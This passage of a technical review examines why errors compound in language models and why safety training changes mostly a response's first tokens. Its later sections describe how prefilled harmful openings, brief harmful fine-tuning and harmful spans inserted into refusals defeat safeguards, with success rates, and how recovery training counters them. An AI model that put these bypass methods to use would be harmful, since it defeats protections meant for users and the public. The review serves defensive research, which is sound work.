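| Sampling, top-p with p at 0.94 | 49% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% |

Error can grow near-quadratically and still be far below the theoretical worst case. Over 512 tokens, the worst case is 512 times the error of a model with no accumulation. GPT-2 under greedy decoding had about 1.6 times the error of a model with no accumulation.

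The experiment also showed why perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, misses the problem. Perplexity is the exponential of the average per-token loss on real text, so it only tests the model on prefixes that people wrote. Its logarithm had a correlation of 0.9997 with the model's error on real prefixes, which is nearly guaranteed by definition, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity on these articles, yet under greedy decoding it could repeat one sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

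The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues mostly used ordinary sampling over about 60 tokens. If the excess under sampling at temperature 1 rose linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be about 5% over the first 60. Arora's stand-in expert may also score strange text unreliably, because it too was trained only on real prefixes. Still, the greedy loops are hard to dismiss. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for today's systems.

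### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

A prefix can make a model's output worse even when the prefix resembles the training data. A page of wrong sums suggests that the next sum will also be wrong, so a model that has learned to predict text well may continue with errors. For example, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models were more accurate and more confident about the last digit of an answer after correct digits than after wrong ones, even though the last digit in these problems doesn't depend on the digits before it.

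In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning and test it over many steps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the small and medium-sized models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it had to answer without reasoning first.

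This decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added properly to the last total it had given, so one early error didn't make every later answer wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so greater size fixed the problem with length. But even these models became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

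Reasoning did help Qwen3 models, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong, when they wrote out their thinking before answering. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, while asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results. Errors are easier to avoid when the original inputs are still in the context, as they were here, because the model can recompute the answer. It can't do anything comparable when continuing an essay that has drifted into a false premise.

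An experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) distinguishes an error that persists from one that multiplies. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, and its tasks included numbering each line. Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's own last line. The model kept counting correctly from the wrong number, so after another 16 to 20 steps its count was still off by 10 in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

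Other results from the ledger could easily be mistaken for drift. The model's error rate in recognizing repeated records rose from about 0.002 to 0.011 per step in the second half of the task. But the share it missed didn't rise for records last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The extra errors were misses on records last seen much earlier and false alarms on new ones, so the task had become harder. Serval also notes that the share of runs without any error falls over time even if the error rate is constant, so a falling success rate on long tasks isn't evidence that a model is getting worse as it goes.

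False facts in prose are closer to the usual worry about long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked successive claims in long factual answers. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. Part of this could be because models get many things wrong on hard topics. The effect remained in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a single answer can have easy and hard stretches.

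On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims in answers from the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 63% at the start to about 72% at the end. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, it rose from 11% to about 28%. The large model deteriorated more over the course of an answer, in both relative and absolute terms. But its last claims were still far more accurate than the small model's first, so the paper's headline, that bigger models are less reliable, needs closer examination.

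So recent models can carry their own errors forward, and when they don't use reasoning, earlier errors make new ones more likely. It isn't clear that a lower per-token loss would prevent this, because mistakes also tend to cluster in text written by people, and a model that predicted such text perfectly would reproduce those clusters.

### The argument that correctness decays exponentially

Yann LeCun argues against language models that write one token at a time, on the grounds that their errors accumulate. The Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces his definition of $e$ as the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially with length. At $e = 0.01$, only 37% of 100-token answers are correct. LeCun concludes that training can make $e$ smaller but cannot remove the problem.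 PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he extended this conclusion to safety at a New York University seminar in September 2025, saying that such models cannot be made non-toxic and are not controllable.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun has called independence a strong assumption.

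The argument can in fact do without independence. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the tree, given that the response is still in it. The chance of staying in the tree to the end is then exactly

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t).$$

The exponential decay comes from assuming that $e_t$ stays above some fixed level. If the $e_t$ shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 0.2, at least 80% of responses stay correct at any length.

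Self-correction changes what counts as leaving the tree. A wrong intermediate result that the model later fixes hasn't ruled out a correct answer. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a simple formula for repeated revision of an answer. If a round keeps a correct answer correct with probability $c$ and repairs a wrong one with probability $r$, the probability $a_t$ of a correct answer after round $t$ is

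$$a_t = c\,a_{t-1} + r\,(1-a_{t-1}).$$

If we apply the formula loosely to the steps of a long task, a small chance of repair greatly increases the share of correct runs. If each step has a 0.001 chance of breaking a correct state and there is no repair, only about 14% of runs are correct after 2,000 steps. If each step also has a 5% chance of repairing a wrong state, the share of correct runs settles at about 98%.

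It is less certain how often models repair their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reports that correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. Serval's model never repaired its count without a reminder. For harms that can't be undone, $r = 0$, so the outcome depends entirely on how small the error rates are and whether they decrease over the course of the response.

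Even with a constant error rate and no repair, the formula allows for many steps when accuracy per step is high. Sinha and colleagues use it to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to one half. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which under the formula corresponds to an error rate of about 0.0001 per step.

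### Spread evenly or concentrated at a fork

The decay formula also gives every token the same risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose two error rates instead. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where the second rate is close to zero. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Loss on those tokens tracked performance on long tasks closely, and loss on the others hardly at all.

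Arbuzov and colleagues infer that reliability falls much more slowly than exponentially, or levels off. The 9% figure alone doesn't support that. If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text as it gets longer, reliability still decays exponentially, only at a slower rate. The inference holds only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text length, $n$, which they offer as a hypothesis without an experiment of their own to test it.

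Chakrabarti's measurements suggest that errors become more concentrated as models improve. The study compared the probabilities that Qwen3 models and a stronger model gave to the same tokens. Larger Qwen3 models disagreed less with the stronger model on average, but their disagreements were more extreme. Excess kurtosis, which measures how much rare extremes dominate a distribution and is 0 for a bell curve, rose from 8.9 to 33.0 with model size. These disagreements were about factual text, so harmful behavior may not follow the same pattern.

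In practice, it matters a great deal whether risk is spread evenly across tokens or concentrated at a few. Suppose one model has a constant 0.0001 chance of turning harmful at each token, which adds up to a risk of about 18% over 2,000 tokens. A second model has an 18% chance of taking a harmful course at its first token and no risk after that.

| | Constant rate | One fork |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over 2,000 tokens | 18% | 18% |
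| Risk over 4,000 tokens | 33% | 18% |
| Risk if the response stops at 500 tokens | 5% | 18% |
| Remaining risk after 100 harmless tokens, out of 2,000 | 17% | 0% |
| Average loss on a harmless 2,000-token response | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The loss in the last row is the same because both models give the whole response the same probability, so an evaluator who sees only the average loss can't tell them apart. To keep the sums simple, the risk of harm is the only source of uncertainty in either model's wording. Limiting the length of responses would help with the first model but not the second. A monitor would have to watch every token from the first model, but could catch all the harm from the second by checking only the first token of each response.

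A loss that weights all tokens equally suits the first model reasonably well, because every token carries equal risk. Giving some tokens more weight would gain nothing, and only a lower error rate throughout would help. In the second model, one term out of 2,000 carries all the risk, but the loss still responds to it. Cross-entropy pushes up a correct token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so the push is 0.18 at the fork, compared with 0.0001 at each token of the first model.

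Real text, though, also contains a great deal of harmless uncertainty about wording. If that uncertainty adds an average of 1 to the loss per token, the whole response has a loss of about 2,000, of which the fork contributes 0.2. Removing the risk entirely would lower the average by 0.0001, which is too little to notice on a training curve. A developer who knows where the fork is can multiply its weight, which has little downside if only a few tokens need it.

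High loss alone doesn't identify the fork, because many high-loss tokens are only choices between synonyms. A more direct method is to sample many continuations from each successive prefix and see where the share of harmful ones jumps. When a chatbot receives a dangerous request, the obvious place to look first is the opening of its response, where it starts to either refuse or comply.

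## Why does safety training change mostly the first few tokens?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that safety training had changed the base model's distribution mainly over the first few response tokens, which is enough to produce a basic refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment. They studied two open models, Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, and Gemma-7B, released in early 2024, so their figures describe an early generation of small chatbots.

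### Comparing a trained model with its base

Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. At each token position in each answer, they gave the safety-trained model and its base model the same instruction and the same preceding part of the answer, then computed the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

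The curve measures how much training changed what the model would do if something put it in the middle of a harmful answer. For these models, training changed that very little. This is more useful for safety than the divergence between whole responses, which can't be found by adding up these token divergences because GPT-3.5 wrote the prefixes, not the trained model. The paper describes the result as training that uses most of its KL "budget" on the opening, which isn't quite what the curve measures.

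KL divergence also doesn't show whether the model became safer or more dangerous, so a high value late in a response could mean either, as Qi and colleagues point out. A value near zero is easier to interpret, because it means the trained model continues almost exactly as its base model would.

### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Each of the two chatbots usually began its refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues tested how much of the safety came from these words alone by forcing base models, which had no safety training, to begin their responses with these words. GPT-4 judged whether the responses were harmful.

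| Forced opening | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and a base model learns this from ordinary text. Training that only made refusal openings likely would therefore remove most harmful responses to ordinary requests.

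Even in these models, safety training changed something beyond the first two words. When both were forced to begin with "I cannot", the base Llama model gave harmful responses 16.4% of the time and the safety-trained one never did. The opening was identical, so the difference has to come from the tokens after it.

### Undoing safety training in six steps

If a model's safety depends on its opening tokens, a little further training on those tokens should undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses on the benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

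They also recorded the loss and gradients at each token position. At the start of fine-tuning, both were far higher at the first few tokens of the harmful answers than at later ones. The chatbot gave a compliant opening very little probability, but once the opening was in place, it already predicted the rest of the harmful answer fairly well. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model differed from the original chatbot mostly at the first tokens.

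A second experiment tested whether those tokens were responsible. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a modified loss that multiplies each token's gradient by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original chatbot. It falls quickly for tokens two to five and slowly for later tokens. For example, once a token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is 0.02 for the third token and 0.89 for the tenth.

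After fine-tuning on the harmful examples with this loss, Llama gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The figures for Gemma were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint also helped with harmless data. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful responses to 23.4%, while the modified loss kept it at 3.2% with nearly the same summary quality. The modified loss reduced performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

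This is better evidence than the divergence curve because it comes from an intervention. Strongly constraining about the first five tokens preserved most of the refusals. But this only shows that the opening determines whether these models refuse. The weak constraint on later tokens left the model fairly free to learn the harmful continuations, and a test in which the model generates its own opening would not reveal them.

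### Prefixes that training never reaches

Qi and colleagues suggest a simple cause. Fine-tuning on written examples teaches the model to imitate people, and people don't naturally write half a bomb recipe and then refuse to continue. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it rarely receives a penalty for what it would write after one. With either method, the training loss has few or no terms at harmful prefixes.

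*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds two more causes. Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting point, which favors small changes. Early tokens also influence everything after them, so changing them is an efficient way to change the whole response. Both explanations are plausible, but neither predicts how much training changes the tenth or hundredth token. Two papers from 2026 try to derive this amount.

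### Harm that an early token settles

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from an objective for whole responses. Let $\text{Harm}(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for a complete response. Training minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D(P \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}),$$

where $P$ is the model, $P_{\text{base}}$ is the base model and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against staying close to the base.

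The analysis follows the expected harm as the response grows. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the first $t$ tokens are known, with the model sampling the rest. Before any token, $h_0$ is the overall expected harm. At the end, $h_T$ is the actual score. Each token changes the expectation by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, so

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t.$$

Each change averages zero given the prefix, because $h_{t-1}$ is the average of $h_t$ over the possible next tokens. Changes at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the final score. Young calls position $t$'s contribution, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, its harm information.

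In the two-step example, the expected harm starts at 0.009. The first token raises it to 0.9 if it is "comply", which has probability 0.01, and lowers it to 0 if it is "refuse". The average squared change is

$$I_1 = 0.01 \times 0.891^2 + 0.99 \times 0.009^2 = 0.00802.$$

The second step matters only after "comply", where harm occurs with probability 0.9. The variance there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so $I_2 = 0.01 \times 0.09 = 0.00090$. $I_1$ and $I_2$ add up to 0.00892, the variance of an event with probability 0.009, and the first token accounts for 90% of that total.

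Harm information matters for training through the gradient of expected harm, which is the average of the harm score times the gradient of the response's log-probability. The score is a sum of changes $\Delta_s$, and the gradient of the log-probability is a sum of token terms, so their product has one term for each pair of positions $s$ and $t$.

Most of these products average zero. If the change came before token $t$, it is already a fixed number when the model draws token $t$, and the gradient of a token's log-probability averages zero. If the change comes after token $t$, the change itself averages zero. Only pairs at the same position remain:

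$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A position contributes to the gradient only if some available next tokens lead to more harm than others. Suppose the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. Then $h_t$ no longer depends on later tokens, so the covariance is zero and positions after $k$ contribute nothing. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon.

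This argument uses a harm score for complete responses and training samples from the model itself, not a per-token loss. Replacing a per-token loss with a reward for whole responses therefore doesn't guarantee larger changes to later tokens.

### How far the zero-gradient theorem applies

The theorem requires the opening to determine the harm exactly, which practically never happens under ordinary sampling. Every token has some probability, so a response that opens with a refusal can still turn harmful at any point before it ends. The base Llama model's responses did so after "I cannot" in 16.4% of cases.

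For the approximate case, Young proves that the size of the gradient at position $t$ is at most $\sqrt{I_t F}$, where $F$ bounds how sensitive the token probabilities are to the parameters. The two-step example is small enough to compare this bound with the true gradient. Give each of the two choices its own adjustable score:

| | "Comply" at the first token | Harm after "comply" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm information | 0.00802 | 0.00090 |
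| Actual gradient | 0.00891 | 0.00090 |
| Young's bound | 0.0089 | 0.0090 |

The actual gradient is ten times smaller at the second step than at the first, as the theory suggests, but the bound is about the same at both. The bound is loose here because the gradient at the second step comes from a single rare prefix. So the bound is consistent with training concentrating on the opening, but doesn't prove that this happens.

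Young also concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective, however good the optimization is. This is correct when there is an exact early horizon, but it fails in the two-step example, where the optimum is deep because it changes the second step as well as the first. With the original model as the base, the objective over all possible distributions is minimized by multiplying the base probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ and rescaling. With $\lambda = 5$, this gives "comply" a probability of 0.0011 and cuts the probability of harm after "comply" from 0.9 to 0.06.

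Gradient training can miss the deeper change that the objective favors. Suppose a developer reduces expected harm in small gradient steps and stops when the probability of "comply" reaches 0.001. The resulting model almost always refuses in ordinary use, as does the model with the deeper change. But when someone forces the response to open with "comply", the gradient-trained model is harmful 87% of the time, compared with 6% for the other. The training signal for the deeper change arrives only when the model samples "comply", which happens less and less often during training. This supports the simpler explanation from Qi and colleagues, that training rarely reaches the harmful prefixes.

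Young's account of the divergence curve has a related weakness. For small $\lambda$ and separate parameters at each position, the theory shows that the average divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most proportional to $I_t$, and Young presents this as a basis for the measurements by Qi and colleagues. But the average is over prefixes that the trained model writes, while Qi and colleagues measured divergence after harmful prefixes, which the trained model almost never writes. The average can therefore be small even when the divergence after harmful prefixes is large. In the deep solution above, the second-step divergence is 1.96 after "comply" but averages only 0.002 over the model's own prefixes.

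Real networks share parameters across positions, so a change made for the first token also alters the model's predictions for the hundredth. Young covers these side effects in an appendix. Beyond an exact horizon, they are uncorrelated with harm. The theory therefore predicts that, late in a harmful response, a trained model will differ from its base model but will be no more likely to turn back to a refusal.

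### Refusals that continue by themselves

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look at the refusal tokens instead. A base model that has read "I cannot fulfill your request" can continue the refusal without further training. They call this tendency to continue a text in the direction it has taken "autoregressive consistency". If the model predicts the rest of the refusal confidently, training on those later tokens changes it little, and most of the learning happens at the tokens that start the refusal.

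Their proof assumes that, after some position, the base model gives the next token of each training response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$. Let $p$ be the next-token distribution, $y$ the token in the training text, and $A$ the matrix that records how each probability responds to each of the network's raw scores. Then

$$\|A\|^2 \le 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \le 1 - p(y)^2 < 2\varepsilon,$$

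where $\|A\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. When the model is nearly certain, small changes in its scores hardly move its probabilities, so the gradient from that position is small too. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the squared size is below 0.02.

The result covers both fine-tuning on refusals and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. For DPO, the assumption must also hold for the harmful responses.

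Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of response, but leveled off at around 0.5. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable, and they call the result a soft version of their assumption.

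That describes the text fairly, but it isn't enough for the proof. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound on $\|A\|^2$ is 1, and even a coin flip between two tokens gives only 0.25, so the bound rules nothing out. At a mean probability of 0.5, cross-entropy's average push on a token's score is also still half the maximum. Over a refusal, which can run to 300 tokens, these pushes partly cancel, and many concern only the wording, but there is no reason to assume their total is negligible compared with the pushes on the first five tokens.

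The theorem about a full training run also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which caps the total distance the parameters can move. The model's predictions for late tokens therefore stay close to the base model's partly because the whole model stays close to the base model.

Even if base models were nearly certain of late refusal tokens, and so learned little from them, that would not determine what they write after a harmful opening. The consistency argument is more informative here. Models also continue harmful text readily, so without a training signal at harmful prefixes, they keep a strong tendency to carry on. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could also redirect the response, so the tendency isn't specific to openings.

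Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, that gradients weaken at later positions because those tokens depend on longer contexts and influence fewer predictions after them. This explanation seems too general, because if long contexts alone weakened learning, fine-tuning on any long text would mostly teach its opening. Qi and colleagues recorded the largest gradients where the loss was largest, which suggests that the size of a token's gradient depends on how surprising the token is rather than on its position.

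### Deeper changes in newer models

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. Later measurements support this caution, though they are not all of the same quantity.

Bach and colleagues compared the trained and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI. The divergence was about 1.8 per token at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. Divergence again falls with position, but the late value is not close to zero, and 18 late tokens add up to about as much divergence as the first five.

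Much of the late difference may have little to do with safety, since chat training also changes a model's style. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favored more than the trained one were mainly punctuation, formatting and common words. They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training, but because probabilities sum to one, any change to a distribution makes some tokens less likely, even if it makes the model perfectly safe. The pattern is at least as consistent with Young's prediction of late changes unrelated to harm.

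*SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason about safety, then compares them with the base model on safety and general questions. The divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety questions but was low on general ones, so an overall change of style can't explain it. But reasoning about safety is itself a new kind of text for the model, and would produce some divergence even if the final decision never changed.

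In other reasoning models, the divergence does relate to safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that, in small models trained on the reasoning of larger ones, unsafe responses diverged less from the base model on average than safe ones. The paper attributes the unsafe responses to behavior left over from the base model. This is plausible, but training taught refusals with explicit reasoning most directly, so they would differ more from the base model whether or not that explanation is right.

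*ShallowDefend* (2026) separates the start of a response from the point of decision. The model first writes an assessment of the conversation, then commits to a decision with a single token, and then replies. The divergence caused by alignment training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token, and then gradually disappeared. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe.

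This result is the best support for the central idea in Young's paper, despite the problems with the exact theorem. Training changed the model most where it decided what to do, which in this case was not at the beginning of the response. Ordinary chatbots change most at their first tokens because that is where they refuse. The changes also faded after the decision, so moving the decision later doesn't by itself train the model to reverse a bad one.

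DPO can produce large changes far into a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in refusals others had removed. They then measured how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 held-out harmful responses. Under standard DPO, the average drop at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3, which corresponds to dividing a token's probability by about 27. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with a theorem in which the probabilities of late tokens barely change.

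Their own method lowered these tokens further. It trains on easy pairs before hard ones, in three stages, and after each stage the latest model becomes the new reference model that anchors DPO. The average drop at positions 20 to 100 rose to 9.0. Kumar and colleagues call this deeper alignment, but the drop over all positions grew about threefold and the late drop 2.7-fold. The change grew nearly everywhere, and the opening's share of it did not shrink. Updating the reference model also lets training move further from the original model, which may explain much of the increase.

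Their evaluation also shows that a large change in late tokens does not guarantee safe responses. Standard DPO had made late harmful tokens 27 times less likely, but the models trained with it still gave harmful responses in 34% to 60% of cases when the test forced a harmful opening. The new method reduced this to between 15% and 29%. The remaining harmful responses may be worded differently from the 200 measured texts.

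These newer studies all use open models of modest size. Measuring divergence requires the next-token probabilities of both the trained model and its base, which developers don't usually release for their strongest systems. Even with full access, a change late in the response that makes a model safer can produce the same divergence as one that alters its punctuation. Young therefore proposes also measuring, at the same positions, the probability that the model turns back to a refusal partway through a harmful response.

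## Can a model recover once a harmful response has begun?

When an interface lets a caller prefill the response, the caller can start the model on an opening that safety training made very unlikely. Let $s$ be the first $k$ tokens of a harmful response $y$. By the chain rule,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(s \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x, s).$$

Safety training can make this product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful response has probability 0 but the rest would follow it with probability 1. The model never writes this response on its own but always completes it when a caller supplies the first token. Prefilling removes the first factor, so the result depends only on the second, which ordinary safety tests rarely measure.

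Lowering the second factor can also make ordinary responses safer, because a model sometimes samples a bad opening without being forced to. In the two-step example, cutting the probability of harm after "comply" from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the risk in an ordinary sample almost as much as the further training on refusals did.

### How quickly refusals disappear

Qi and colleagues supplied safety-trained models with the first few tokens of harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests and had GPT-4 judge the continuations. The share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% with five tokens supplied, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. Most of the rise came within the first five tokens, where these models normally either refuse or start to comply.

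In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested newer models and much longer openings. They had a deliberately misaligned GPT model write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then had other models continue from the beginnings of these answers. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a 25-token opening cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer openings, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

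The two studies measure different things. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". They therefore counted harmless continuations without such a phrase as failures, and continuations that refused but then gave the harmful content anyway as successes. So a refusal rate of 10% doesn't imply that 90% of the continuations were harmful.

The figures vary widely between papers, even for the same model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues found 42% to 57%, while *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the published version of Bach, Nguyen and colleagues' paper on incomplete learning, reports 23.0%. Lyu and colleagues found 75% to 84% in a copy of the model that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. The studies used different requests, openings and judges, so comparisons before and after a remedy within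 one study are more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Training the model to turn back

The loss in ordinary safety training has few terms at harmful prefixes, so the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 sets of three texts: a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The loss for one example is

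$$-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

which has terms only for the refusal's tokens. The harmful tokens serve as context, so the training never rewards the model for writing them. In half of the examples $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

The training texts break off in the middle of a dangerous instruction and switch to an apology. To protect the model's other abilities, the training also includes harmless requests with the original model's own answers, and gives these examples 80% of the weight.

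| Fixed harmful tokens | Harmful responses, original Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful responses after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training still uses a per-token loss, so this large improvement came entirely from adding prefixes. Recovery training works much like DAgger, except that DAgger collects its prefixes from the learner's own behavior. Qi and colleagues had to take their harmful openings from stored answers because a safety-trained model so rarely writes them.

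After recovery training, the model also did better when it wrote its own openings. An attack that varies the decoding settings until a harmful response appears succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests before the training and 11.3% after. The success rate of an automated attack on the prompt fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Some of this improvement may come from the half of the training examples that were ordinary refusals, since those make a harmful opening less likely.

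General ability declined only slightly. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming changed by about a point at most, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

### Openings unlike the ones in training

A caller can choose an opening that is longer than those in training, or of a different kind. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to recover using refusals within the first hundred tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% for the model without that training. On HEx-PHI, the figures were 47.0% and 1.3%. They describe an arms race between training depth and prefill depth. That seems a little too pessimistic, since the training carried over to openings five times as long as any it had covered. Still, the model failed to refuse about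 half of the requests.

Lyu and colleagues instead placed a harmful span inside a refusal that was already under way, a case that ordinary training covers no better than a harmful opening. Their remedy also trains on such cases. For each refusal, it tries 32 random positions for a 50-token harmful span and selects the one where the average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation is highest relative to that of the most likely of four short refusals. It then trains the model to give the refusal from that point.

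| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 50 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful spans inside refusals | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The table gives the share of harmful responses. Training on harmful spans inside refusals generalized almost completely to harmful openings, although its examples seldom had the harmful text at the very start, while training on openings generalized only partly to spans inside refusals. Varying the position of the harmful text may teach the model to respond to the text itself, whereas examples that all have the same form may let it rely on that form. Selecting the hardest position may also have helped, and the comparison doesn't separate the two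 effects.

All the training spans were 50 tokens long. Doubling that length at the start of the response roughly doubled the failures under either method. Doubling it inside a refusal caused a smaller increase for the model trained on spans placed there, perhaps because the earlier part of the refusal was still in context and the model could resume it.

Further training can also weaken a model's ability to recover, even when the data is harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 50 steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless data reduced the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made a model slightly more resistant to losing its safety during harmless fine-tuning. Both results can hold if the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests at the start of a response but no longer recovers once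 a harmful response has begun. A developer who adapts a model and then retests only whether it refuses at the start would miss this change.

### What a recovery penalty can promise

Young, who argued that standard training gives no signal after the point where harm is settled, proposes adding a signal at every position. The new objective adds a penalty for failing to recover:

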